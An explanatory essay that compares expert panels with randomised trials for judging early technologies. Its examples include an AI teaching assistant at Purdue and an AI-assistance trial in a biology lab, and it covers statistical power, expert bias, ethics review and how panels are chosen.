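# Expert Panels in Place of Experiments in Early Technology Evaluation

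## What an expert panel measures and what an experiment measures

Developers of a new technology usually want to know whether it works before many people depend on it. They can ask a few experts to judge it, or they can run an experiment in which more people use it and researchers record what happens. Expert judgement is quicker and cheaper. Military planners, software designers and medical researchers have relied on it for decades, and developers of AI assistants now do too. But the two methods measure different things, and a technology can do well on one and poorly on the other.

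PeteChat, an AI teaching assistant for a Python programming course at Purdue University in the United States, was evaluated by an expert panel, which is cheaper than an experiment. The team built it on a model from Meta's Llama-3 family, which they began adapting to course materials in 2024, and wanted it to give students hints instead of finished homework. *Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes four sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, held to find weaknesses in the first prototype. Two participants were teaching assistants on the course, one was an expert in interface design, and one was a software developer from the team that built PeteChat. The paper classes the developer's session as "stakeholder reflection", not independent evaluation, so the panel had at most three independent judges.

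The sessions were still productive. The interface expert noticed that new users did not know what to ask, that the sidebar was closed when the program opened, and that a white text box on a dark background was hard to read. The teaching assistants scored sample answers for accuracy and described what took up their time, such as students who appeal a grade without knowing why they lost points. The team based eight design decisions on these sessions and on records of earlier use, including an open sidebar with example questions and a mode that refuses to give complete solutions to current assignments.

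Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether students who use PeteChat learn more, and they report no learning outcomes. The teaching assistants said that homework scores often ran above 95% while exam performance dropped, and they blamed heavy use of tools like ChatGPT. They may well be right, but the exams could have been harder that year, or the students weaker, and there was no comparable class without ChatGPT to check against. The records of earlier use cover 31 conversations from autumn 2025 with a version that had no guardrails. In those conversations, 22% of students' messages about homework probed the system's limits, and no message in any setting built on a hint. The records don't include how much the students knew afterwards, so they don't settle the question either.

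PeteChat's evaluation was an early one, which developers make while they can still change the design cheaply. An expert panel is a small group of people whom the developers choose for their professional knowledge and ask to judge a technology. PeteChat's panel was informal. The questions differed from one participant to the next, nobody tested how accurate the members' judgements were, and there was no set rule for combining their answers. The first author summarised each session and went over the summaries with a colleague. In structured elicitation, by contrast, the organisers follow a set procedure for asking experts for judgements and combining them, and they usually ask each expert how uncertain they are.

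Li and colleagues describe their participants as a purposive sample, meaning people chosen for what they know instead of drawn at random from a population. Purposive sampling sacrifices representativeness, which is how closely a group matches a stated population. The loss depends on the population: two teaching assistants may represent the teaching staff of a Python course fairly well but its students hardly at all. Gordon (2016) openly accepts this loss in *The Delphi Method*, a guide to one form of structured elicitation. Such a panel needs knowledgeable people who are not representative, and its result does not predict what a larger population or another panel would answer.

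To find out whether PeteChat improves learning, researchers would need a randomised controlled trial (RCT). They would randomly assign some students to use PeteChat and the rest to a control group, which would go without the technology or keep whatever help it would otherwise have had. Both groups would then sit the same exam. If students chose their own group, the keener ones might pick PeteChat and score higher because they were keener. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute to PeteChat any difference in scores that is too large to be due to chance. Such a trial takes many students and a good part of a term, and normally needs approval from an ethics board, as the four PeteChat sessions also did.

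### Three kinds of question

Developers ask panels three kinds of question: what is wrong with a product's design, how good its outputs are, and how it will affect people. To see how much of each answer an expert can observe, suppose a company has made a phone app that rewrites hospital discharge letters in plain language for patients, and asks an interface designer, a pharmacist and a ward nurse to judge it.

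The designer looks for faults in the app and sees that the dose of each medicine appears only after the patient scrolls down. This is an observation that anyone can confirm. Her next claim, that patients will miss the dose, is a prediction. If patients scroll down without trouble, she has raised a false alarm, which is a problem that experts report but users do not have.

Nielsen and Molich (1990) faced the same difficulty in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, an early study of quick expert inspection of software. They counted as a problem anything that "could be expected to bother some users during some reasonable use", but they had not tested whether the listed problems troubled real users. They defended the lists by arguing that most of the problems were obvious from established knowledge in the field, and that at least 34 people had worked through each interface, so any major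 problem would probably have annoyed one of them enough to report it. The second argument is stronger because it treats the evaluators as users. If a development team could not agree whether a problem was real, Nielsen and Molich would settle the question by testing with users.

The pharmacist rates outputs by comparing ten rewritten letters with the originals, and finds one in which "one tablet twice daily" has become "two tablets twice daily". He has nearly everything he needs to judge this, since he can see the source and the output and has a clear standard of correctness. The nurse's verdict that the letters are easy to understand is weaker evidence, because the intended reader is a tired eighty-year-old patient with a small screen.

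*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations of AI systems, separates experts from intended users because experts can give more reliable judgements than laypeople but may not see a system as its users do. One of its examples is a tutoring system for students that teachers evaluated. It also distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, of what a system can do internally, from extrinsic evaluation, of how it performs in real-world use, and advises researchers to ask how well intrinsic results track extrinsic ones.

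Then the company asks about the effect it hopes for, which is that more patients will take their medicines correctly a month after leaving hospital. Nobody on the panel can observe this, because it has not happened yet, and forecasting it requires several guesses in a row. If half the patients open the app, 60% of those read the letter to the end, 20% of those learn something they would otherwise have got wrong, and half of those act on it, the app changes what 3 patients in 100 do. An expert who puts the four shares at 70%, 80%, 30% and 70% arrives at almost 12 in 100. Each guess looks plausible, yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of about four. The pharmacist could be right about every letter and still be very wrong about the effect.

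The forecast must also allow for what patients would have done without the app. Suppose that after a month, 72% of patients with the app take their medicines correctly, compared with 69% of a control group that receives ordinary letters and the usual help from relatives and pharmacists. The app's effect is then only 3 percentage points. A panel that heard only about the app's users would lack the baseline needed to calculate that effect.

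An experiment measures an average effect on the people who took part, for the outcome the researchers chose and the version they tested. It does not by itself explain that effect. The hidden dose might be why the gain was 3 points and not 6, but a trial that only counted correctly taken medicines would not show this. Researchers can also bias an experiment. Greenberg and Buxton's 2008 paper *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* complains that designers of new interfaces tend to build a test situation that favours their own technique and then show that it wins there, which is weak science however careful the statistics. The paper also warns that testing a rough design too early can put an end to a promising idea. It argues that the method should follow from the question, and that the reasoned opinions of experienced designers should count for as much as measured results.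 That seems fair for faults, which designers can look for in the design itself, but it is much harder to accept for effects.

### Opinion as measurement

An expert's estimate is a measurement and, like any measurement, can have random error and bias. Random error is the scatter between experts, or between one expert's answers on different days. Bias is error in a common direction. If *b* is the bias that the experts share and *σ* is the standard deviation of their individual answers, the average of *n* independent experts has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. Adding experts reduces only the second term.

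Suppose the invented app's true effect is 3 points, and experts of this type guess 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Their bias is 7 points. A panel of four has a typical error of about 7.6 points (the square root of 49 + 9), and a panel of 36 has one of about 7.1. Using nine times as many experts reduces the error by only half a point. The larger panel would also look more trustworthy than it is, because a second panel of 36 would give nearly the same wrong answer. Shared training or a shared stake in the product can cause this kind of bias, which is why having a developer on the panel is a problem.

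Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found both sampling error and bias in group estimates made in experiments at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He asked students for figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. If their answers had scattered around the truth without bias, he could have calculated from the scatter how far a group's median should miss. The groups missed by more than that, so their answers were also biased. Groups that disagreed more erred more on average, but disagreement was a poor guide to error on any single question, with a correlation of 0.26.

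Dalkey also compared the reliability of a panel to the reproducibility of an experiment, in that another analyst using different but equally competent experts should get a similar answer. In his data, answers did vary less from group to group when the groups were larger. But he had drawn those groups at random from his pool of answers, and he noted that small advisory groups are probably never random samples of the available experts. His result therefore can't be used to show that a purposively chosen panel is reliable. Even if different panels consistently gave the same answer, they could all share the same bias.

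Only a later outcome can show whether a panel was right. Checking a list of faults means seeing what happens when users try the design, and checking a forecast of effects means running the experiment that the panel was supposed to replace. RAND's researchers understood early on that panels needed checking. Dalkey chose almanac questions because the answers were on record, and Gordon recalls an in-house project that combined horse-racing experts' tips, which anyone could compare with the results within a day.

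Forecasts about technology take longer to check. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a long-range study with 82 panellists in 1964. In a later review, Gordon credits the panel with foreseeing organ transplants and automated translation. He lists controlled fusion power, a manned landing on Mars and a world population below 6 billion in 2000 among the forecasts that failed. Gordon was reviewing his own study, and he describes the review as cursory. He gives examples without a count, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

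### Origins of the two traditions

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND was questioning experts systematically by 1951, when it asked seven of them how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the technique that grew out of this work, a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback of opinion between rounds. Thousands of Delphi studies followed. Sackman, also a RAND author, was one of the harshest critics. His *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and he wanted rigorous questionnaires and experiments in its place.

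Software companies adopted expert inspection largely because it was cheap. When Nielsen and Molich presented their method in 1990, they cited a survey in which only 6% of Danish companies with software projects asked users to think aloud while trying a program, and none used any other test with users. Nielsen reports in *Getting Usability Used* that four years later Microsoft's usability manager named this kind of inspection among the company's major recent changes. Medicine, meanwhile, had come to favour experiments over expert opinion. In 1979 a Canadian task force on health check-ups graded randomised trials as good evidence (level I) and expert opinion as poor (level III), and the Oxford scale of Phillips, Ball and colleagues (2009) still put expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal at the bottom. Such scales rank study designs by their potential for bias in testing whether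 a treatment works, so they have little bearing on a panel that looks for faults. The GRADE Working Group objected in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* that the Canadian scheme was too simple even for treatments, because it left open whether a small, badly designed trial should still count as level I.

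## What a full experiment costs, and when it is worth the price

### How many people a trial needs

Even a well-designed trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Researchers plan for this with statistical power, which is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. They usually aim for 80%, and so accept a one-in-five chance of missing it. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered statisticians a rule short enough to memorise. In a trial with two equal groups, each group needs about

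*n* = 16/*d*²

people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations: the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the rule from the standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is how far that difference typically strays by chance. If individual results have a standard deviation of *σ* and each group has *n* people, the standard error is *σ*√(2/*n*). At the usual 5% level, researchers count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect exactly that large would fall short of the threshold in half of all trials. For 80% of trials to pass, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the true effect, *dσ*, equal to 2.8 × *σ*√(2/*n*) gives *n* = 2 × 2.8²/*d*², or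 15.7/*d*², which Lehr rounds up to 16/*d*².

Suppose exam scores in a programming course have a standard deviation of 12 points. If an AI tutor raises the average by 6 points, *d* is 0.5 and the trial needs 64 students per group. If it raises the average by 2.4 points, *d* is 0.2 and the trial needs 400 per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of students needed. For 90% power, Lehr replaces the 16 in his formula, 16/*d*², with 21.

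When an outcome is either success or failure, the success rates determine the scatter. If a tool raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the required sample size is 2.8² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1², or about 196 people per group. Lehr's shortcut uses the average rate of 15% for both groups and gives 204. The invented app for hospital letters, which raised correct use of medicines from 69% to 72%, would need about 3,700 patients per group.

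The researchers have to guess the size of the effect before they can choose the number of people, and they may well ask experts for the guess. If a panel expects the app to add 10 points, the formula gives only about 310 patients per group. If the true effect is 3 points, a trial of that size has roughly a 13% chance of detecting it, and the developers might drop a useful app. Smaller errors matter too. In one of Columbia's examples, a trial needs 64 people per group to detect a 10-point difference in IQ when the standard deviation is 20, but slight changes to both inputs move the answer between about 30 and 160. Better measurement can greatly reduce the number of people needed. With a standard deviation of 10, the same trial needs 16 per group.

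Four experts cannot replace these participants, even if they use the product themselves. A comparison of two groups of four could reliably detect only a difference of at least two standard deviations, which would mean that the average person with the tool outscored about 98% of people without it. The rule also overstates the power of small groups. Lehr calculated that six people per group give 72% power, not the 80% his formula predicts. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If four people use a product without an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 53%, because at that rate all four would avoid an accident about one time in twenty. It takes about 300 users without an accident to bring that limit down to 1%.

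Usually, though, the experts aren't users. The *n* in the formula is the number of people with recorded outcomes, so four experts' forecasts of whether patients will take their medicines add nothing to it. The formula doesn't apply to finding design flaws, such as a dose hidden at the bottom of a screen, for which one careful designer may be enough.

### What ethical review protects

A trial also might harm the people who take part, and an ethics board has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The US rules for research on people, the Common Rule (part 46 of title 45 of the federal code), require a board of at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. According to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are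 reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the selection of participants is fair. It also checks consent and privacy. For a trial of the hospital app, a board would probably ask who checks the rewritten letters for wrong doses, and whether a confused patient can call someone.

Under the rules, a person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information *about* them by interacting with them, intervening in their life or using identifiable private records. The activity must also be research, defined as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Patients in the app trial qualify because researchers change what the patients read and then record what they do. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company that pays for its own study may therefore fall outside it, although state law or a partner university's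 policy may still require a review.

Experts who judge a product are often not human subjects, because the information they give is about the product. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Is Your Interview or Survey Research “About Whom”?* gives the example of 30 soldiers who rate two systems from 1 to 10. The soldiers are not human subjects if the researchers want to know which system is better, but they become human subjects if the researchers use the same ratings to find out how consistently each soldier rates. Duke University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* applies the same distinction to research on bank loans. A researcher who asks bankers how their bank grants loans is consulting experts, but one who asks borrowers how the loans changed their lives is studying the borrowers.

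A study is therefore not exempt from human subject review just because it questions experts. The Naval Postgraduate School says that asking a squad leader to name the biggest threats to national security is human subject research, because the answer reveals a general attitude and not an assessment within his expertise. Developers who only collect a pharmacist's verdict on ten letters may need no review, but researchers who test how often pharmacists miss a wrong dose are studying the pharmacists. Testing the accuracy of panel members is the best protection against a bad panel, but it can make them human subjects.

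Even then, the study may be exempt from most of the rules. The Common Rule exempts surveys and interviews if nobody can readily identify the participants from the records, or if disclosing their answers would not reasonably put them at legal risk or damage their finances, careers or reputations. Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions with consenting adults, such as having them solve puzzles. Some experiments in schools and universities are also exempt, including comparisons of teaching techniques that are unlikely to keep students from learning the required material. A randomised trial of an AI tutor might qualify, so an experiment does not always need review at a full board meeting.

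### How researchers classify their experts

Researchers handle ethics review differently for very similar panels. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts to score 18 simulated counselling sessions between AI systems. They regarded the experts as "professional collaborators or subject-matter contributors" and judged that the study needed no ethics review. They obtained the experts' written consent but no institutional ruling. This would not have been allowed under Duke's guidance, which leaves the decision to the ethics board's staff.

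In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) gave five professors a comparable task, rating AI-generated hypotheses about what makes arguments persuasive. The researchers obtained approval from their institutions. *ExCritique* (2026), in which people evaluated AI-generated explanations, also had approval before data collection. Its researchers had more reason to seek approval because they recorded participants' voices and screens.

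In medicine, *MedEvoEval* (2026) used paid experts to audit model outputs, and an institution said that ethics approval did not apply to them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) received an exemption from a board called Rapid IRB. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses, was also exempt, on the grounds that professional consultants were evaluating AI content and the work was not human subjects research. That reasoning is doubtful because exempt studies are a category of human subjects research under the Common Rule. The study also included interviews with the psychiatrists about their clinical frameworks, to explain why they disagreed, and at least that part was about the psychiatrists by the Naval Postgraduate School's test.

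The differences seem to come from institutions' habits more than from the risk to the experts, which is small in all these studies. A developer who plans to publish should ask the board in any case, because the answer usually comes quickly. The University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) and Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) report how long their boards take. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) quotes medians from AAHRPP, the body that accredits such boards. Full review requires a board meeting, while one or a few experienced reviewers can handle expedited review of low-risk work.

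| Typical days from submission to decision | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, behavioural board, year to June 2025 | 55 | 33 | 10.5 |
| University of Michigan, medical board, year to June 2025 | 57 | 27 | 14 |
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| AAHRPP median, quoted by Indiana University | 42 | 18 | 10 |

Michigan's figures are averages of quarterly medians and include the time researchers spent correcting their applications. Individual projects can take much longer. Boston's full-board decisions took between 1 and 109 days, and Michigan's behavioural board averaged 157.5 days for full review in fiscal 2022. Still, full review typically takes two to six weeks longer than an exemption. That delay matters to a team that wants an answer this month, but it is a weak reason to give up a year-long experiment. A panel may also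 have to wait, since Michigan took 8 or 9 days to confirm that a project needed no review.

### The price and calendar of one trial

Running the experiment usually costs far more than getting it approved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site that measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a technology than without it. The team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. The tasks, such as growing cells and copying DNA, together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training but no scientific instruction.

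Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, put its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That is about $12,400 per participant. The trial took the full attention of four people for over a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work began. Four new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, came out while the trial ran. The paper is dated February 2026, six months after the last session, and describes models from mid-2025.

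For comparison, Kiuchi and colleagues paid experts 500 yen for each set of three transcripts. Their panel completed 54 sets, so the fees came to at most 27,000 yen (roughly 200 US dollars), and probably less because some of the experts were co-authors. The two studies answer different questions, but the difference in cost helps explain why developers ask a panel first.

The Active Site trial was expensive but had limited statistical power. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. By Lehr's rule, detecting even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would have taken about 330 people per group. Dropouts reduced the trial's power further. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Hong and colleagues also recorded intermediate steps, which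 gave them more data to compare than the few completions.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on an earlier pilot, argues against aiming for statistical power at all. It concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes or no, and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. Description helps when nobody knows where novices get stuck. But a company deciding whether to release a model, or whether it needs stronger safeguards first, faces something close to a yes-or-no decision, and a handful of volunteers can't show whether a difference between groups is more than luck.

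Trials can also be cheap. After their expert review, Sengupta and colleagues tested one AI-generated hypothesis on a large company's website by sending half the traffic to a page with a redesigned sign-up form. The new form brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one. The website already had visitors and recorded the outcome, so the researchers did not have to recruit, supervise or assess anyone. Trials cost more when people need weeks to learn a task or when someone must judge whether they succeeded.

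Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. By his figures, writing a set of test questions for AI models in biology can cost as much as a trial. Two leading tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so a team that has recruited its participants can add another AI model cheaply. Developers can, however, rerun question sets on every new model. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and the trial that summer found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. A high score on the questions was evidently a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

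He therefore proposes running trials about twice a year at first, and more often later, to check the cheaper tests that developers use on each model between trials. He also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. If models that score higher on the tests also help people more in the trials, developers can trust the tests more until the next trial. The same check would work for an expert panel that forecasts each trial's result.

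The plan's two trials a year, with a few models in each, give very few data points for estimating how well a cheap test predicts uplift, and the test may become less useful as models change. Righetti only partly addresses this weakness. He expects experienced teams to work faster than the first one did, which seems reasonable, but he helped lead the first trial and has an interest in seeing more trials.

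Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can meaningfully reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows more danger than expected, but it can't do so once outsiders have downloaded the model. He also excludes cases in which the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

### What the answer is worth

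An experiment is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a tool that is worth 100 units if it helps people and −150 if it harms them, and not releasing it is worth 0. If the tool has a 70% chance of helping, releasing it without a trial is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 on average. A perfect experiment would show in advance whether the tool helps or harms, and the company would release it only if it helps. That raises the average to 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the experiment is worth 70 − 25 = 45.

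At a 95% chance of helping, immediate release is worth 87.5 and release after a perfect experiment is worth 95, so the experiment adds only 7.5. A perfect experiment adds the most, 60, at a 60% chance of helping, where the expected gain and loss from immediate release cancel out and the company has no reason to prefer either choice.

Now suppose the experiment costs 20, and the company relies on a panel for the probability. The panel says 95%, but only 70% of the tools that look this good to such experts turn out to help. The panel is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. The company skips the experiment because its apparent value is only 7.5. Its true value was 45, so skipping it loses the company 25 on average. An overcautious panel does less damage here. If it says 70% when 95% is right, the company pays 20 for information worth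 7.5 and wastes 12.5.

An error in the panel's probability matters only if it changes the company's decision. The experiment is worth its cost of 20 at any probability between 20% and about 87%, so a panel that says 80% when the right figure is 70% is wrong by 10 points but leaves the decision unchanged.

Real experiments are less valuable than perfect ones. Suppose a trial has 80% power, and a harmful tool passes it by luck 2.5% of the time. If the tool has a 70% chance of helping and the company releases it only after a pass, the company's average gain is about 55, and the trial is worth about 30, compared with 45 for a perfect trial. Whether a trial is worth its price also depends on how many people will later use the tool, because the gains and losses grow with that number while the cost of the trial hardly changes. At Active Site's price, with the same ratio of gains to losses and a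 70% chance of helping, even a perfect trial would pay for itself only if a helpful tool brought benefits of more than about $4.2 million.

### Delay and the people who bear the risk

One ethical objection to skipping a trial is that it moves the risk to the product's later users. Trial participants have agreed to take part, a board has reviewed the risks, and researchers record what happens to them. Later users, who may number in the thousands, often have none of these protections. Under the Common Rule, boards weigh the risks of the research itself and leave aside the long-range effects of applying its results, so the rule does little for later users. Developers who consult a panel and then release the product can thus avoid ethical review while exposing far more people to the risk than a trial would.

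The usual reply is that waiting also harms people if the tool works. Suppose the tool in the example will be used for two years before something better replaces it, and its gains or losses build up evenly over that time. If the tool helps, a six-month trial before release loses a quarter of its benefit. At a 70% chance of helping, the company can then expect 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 with a perfect trial, compared with 25 for immediate release. The trial is therefore worth 27.5, more than its cost of 20. A year-long trial would be worth only 10, less than its cost. This is a serious argument against slow trials of AI products, which their makers replace quickly.

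But the company could release the tool at once, run the six-month trial alongside, and withdraw the tool if it turns out to be harmful. A helpful tool then keeps its full benefit, and a harmful one does a quarter of its damage. The expected result is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 37.5, or about 59, which is better than waiting. This is the arithmetic behind Righetti's condition, but it leaves out a moral problem, which is that the people harmed in those six months did not agree to take part in a test. Releasing first also makes sense only if the company can undo the release. If the harm comes all at once, or if nobody can withdraw the tool, finding out six months later would not prevent the harm, so the trial has to come first.

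## Choosing the experts: knowledge, track record or representativeness

When developers settle for a panel, their choice of members limits what they can conclude from the answers. They may want people who know the subject, people whose past judgements proved right, or people who resemble some larger group. These aims often conflict. A professor of pharmacology, for example, knows far more about medicines than most patients do and so represents them poorly.

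### What a panel can represent

A panel can represent a profession, the users of a product, or the range of opinion about it. If the company with the app for hospital letters wants to know whether pharmacists would accept the rewritten letters as safe to hand out, it needs a cross-section of the profession, from hospitals and shops, both experienced and newly qualified. To find out whether patients can follow the letters, it needs patients, including some who read poorly or have weak eyesight. To hear every serious objection before going further, it should invite the doctor who thinks the whole idea is dangerous, even if only one doctor in fifty agrees with her. Votes on that last kind of panel mean little, because it deliberately overrepresents rare opinions.

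Estimating what share of users would agree requires a random sample of users. If nine randomly chosen patients all understand the letters, the company can be fairly confident that at least 72% of patients would, because at any lower share the chance of nine successes in a row is below 5%. The same calculation doesn't work for nine pharmacists who all find the letters clear, because the company did not draw them from the patients. Their agreement has no known relation to the share of patients who would agree, and asking ninety pharmacists would not help. If the company picked the pharmacists for their knowledge, it can't estimate the share of pharmacists who would agree either. *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, a report on a medical panel, acknowledges this limitation in its own result and adds that the participants were probably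 unusually motivated.

Random invitations don't guarantee a representative panel, because most people decline. For *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) invited random national samples of English family doctors and mental health specialists to rate treatments. In the groups that worked entirely by post, about 7% of the invited family doctors and 17% of the specialists took part.

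A small panel may still come close to the profession's view. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 American doctors when a patient who has had a heart attack should have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The doctors rated 20 situations on a nine-point scale, and nine experts rated the same situations. On 17 of the 20, the experts' median was within one point of the surveyed doctors' median. Unlike the surveyed doctors, the experts gave lower ratings for older patients. The result is encouraging for carefully chosen panels, but a company that consults only a panel can't check its experts' ratings against the wider profession's without a similar survey.

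### Status and accuracy

When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a letter gives the right dose, accuracy matters more than representativeness. Organisers usually try to find accurate experts by reputation, qualifications and years of experience. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this works, using six workshops held in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. The 123 participants came from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, and their relevant experience ranged from none to 50 years. They introduced themselves, for only about a minute each in two of the workshops, and then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert), according to how well they expected each person to answer questions on the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating from the others.

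Each group then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew, some from unpublished experiments. For each quantity, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. In most of the workshops they saw one another's answers, discussed them and answered again in private. The questions concerned very different quantities, so the researchers rescaled the best guesses to make each question count about equally towards a person's average error.

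Participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with the ratings they received (0.68 to 0.94), and in all six workshops people with more years of experience received higher ratings. But status predicted accuracy poorly. A negative correlation between status and the size of a person's errors would mean that higher-ranked people were more accurate. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second, and none of the twelve was statistically significant.

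No single workshop was large enough to detect a modest link between status and accuracy. A correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant with 25 participants, and about 0.55 with 13. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative, and pooling the workshops gives a correlation of about −0.19 in the first round and −0.18 in the second. Status may therefore help a little in predicting accuracy, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

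Burgman and colleagues also report that a group's average answer was about as accurate as its best-regarded member's, or more accurate, except in one workshop, where that member did slightly better. This comparison favours the groups because it uses their averages from after discussion but the best-regarded members' answers from before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

Panel members still need relevant expertise, because experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople. Experience improves judgement where people soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. An interface designer who often watches people use her screens gets this kind of feedback, unlike a consultant who reviews products and never hears how they fared.

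Journal editors have a lot of practice at judging research, but it seems to give them only a small advantage. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals with 174 junior scholars. Both groups rated short research pitches extracted from 120 published articles, 30 from each of four tiers of journal. A rating was correct if it matched the tier of the article's journal, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

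On average, individual editors were right 36.2% of the time and junior scholars 31.7%. The editors made only 384 ratings in all, so this gap could plausibly be due to chance. Excluding ties, majority votes were right 41.6% of the time for the editors and 40.8% for the juniors. The juniors needed larger panels to come this close, with about 21 of them rating each pitch, compared with about three editors. When the researchers cut the junior panels to the editors' size, the juniors' majority vote was right 36.1% of the time. Among the editors, career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who was right.

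The task was harder than an editor's real work. Journals choose articles partly for their methods and results, which the pitches left out, and a journal's tier is only a rough sign of how good an idea is. But the pitches contained more information than the editors used. Gong and colleagues trained a small language model, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B, on thousands of other pitches labelled with their journals' tiers, and it was right 59.2% of the time. It may have learned more about which topics and styles are common in each tier than about which ideas are good.

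Citations and academic rank also failed to predict accuracy among academics who forecast the results of experiments. Organisers who want accurate members therefore have to test candidates on questions with known answers, and some then give the better scorers more weight. The company with the app could plant wrong doses in some letters and see which pharmacists catch them. Burgman and colleagues recommend test questions that resemble the ones the panel will face, taken from earlier cases, other regions or unpublished data. Only one of their 124 participants refused to let them use the estimates, so experts may mind being tested less than organisers fear. However, a short test is a noisy measure, because someone can do well on five questions by luck.

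### Whether another panel would agree

Organisers who cannot test their experts can at least ask whether a second panel would reach the same verdict. Medical researchers have studied this for the appropriateness method that RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed to judge when a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. Nine experts, five from universities and four from clinical practice, read a review of the evidence. Each then rates the treatment for a long list of situations, from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The experts meet, compare their ratings, discuss the differences and rate again. The treatment counts as appropriate in a situation if the median rating is between 7 and 9 and the members do not disagree too widely. A median of 1 to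 3 makes it inappropriate, and anything between is uncertain.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran this process three times in parallel for each of two procedures: hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers formed the nine-member panels by stratified random sampling, which means dividing the nominees into groups and drawing at random from each. The three panels for each procedure rated the same situations independently. Because the panels differed only in which nominees were drawn, the differences between their ratings show how much the choice among nominees matters. Experts whom the societies would never nominate might have differed more.

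Raw agreement makes panels look more alike than they are, because they would agree on some cases by chance. Researchers correct for this with the kappa statistic:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

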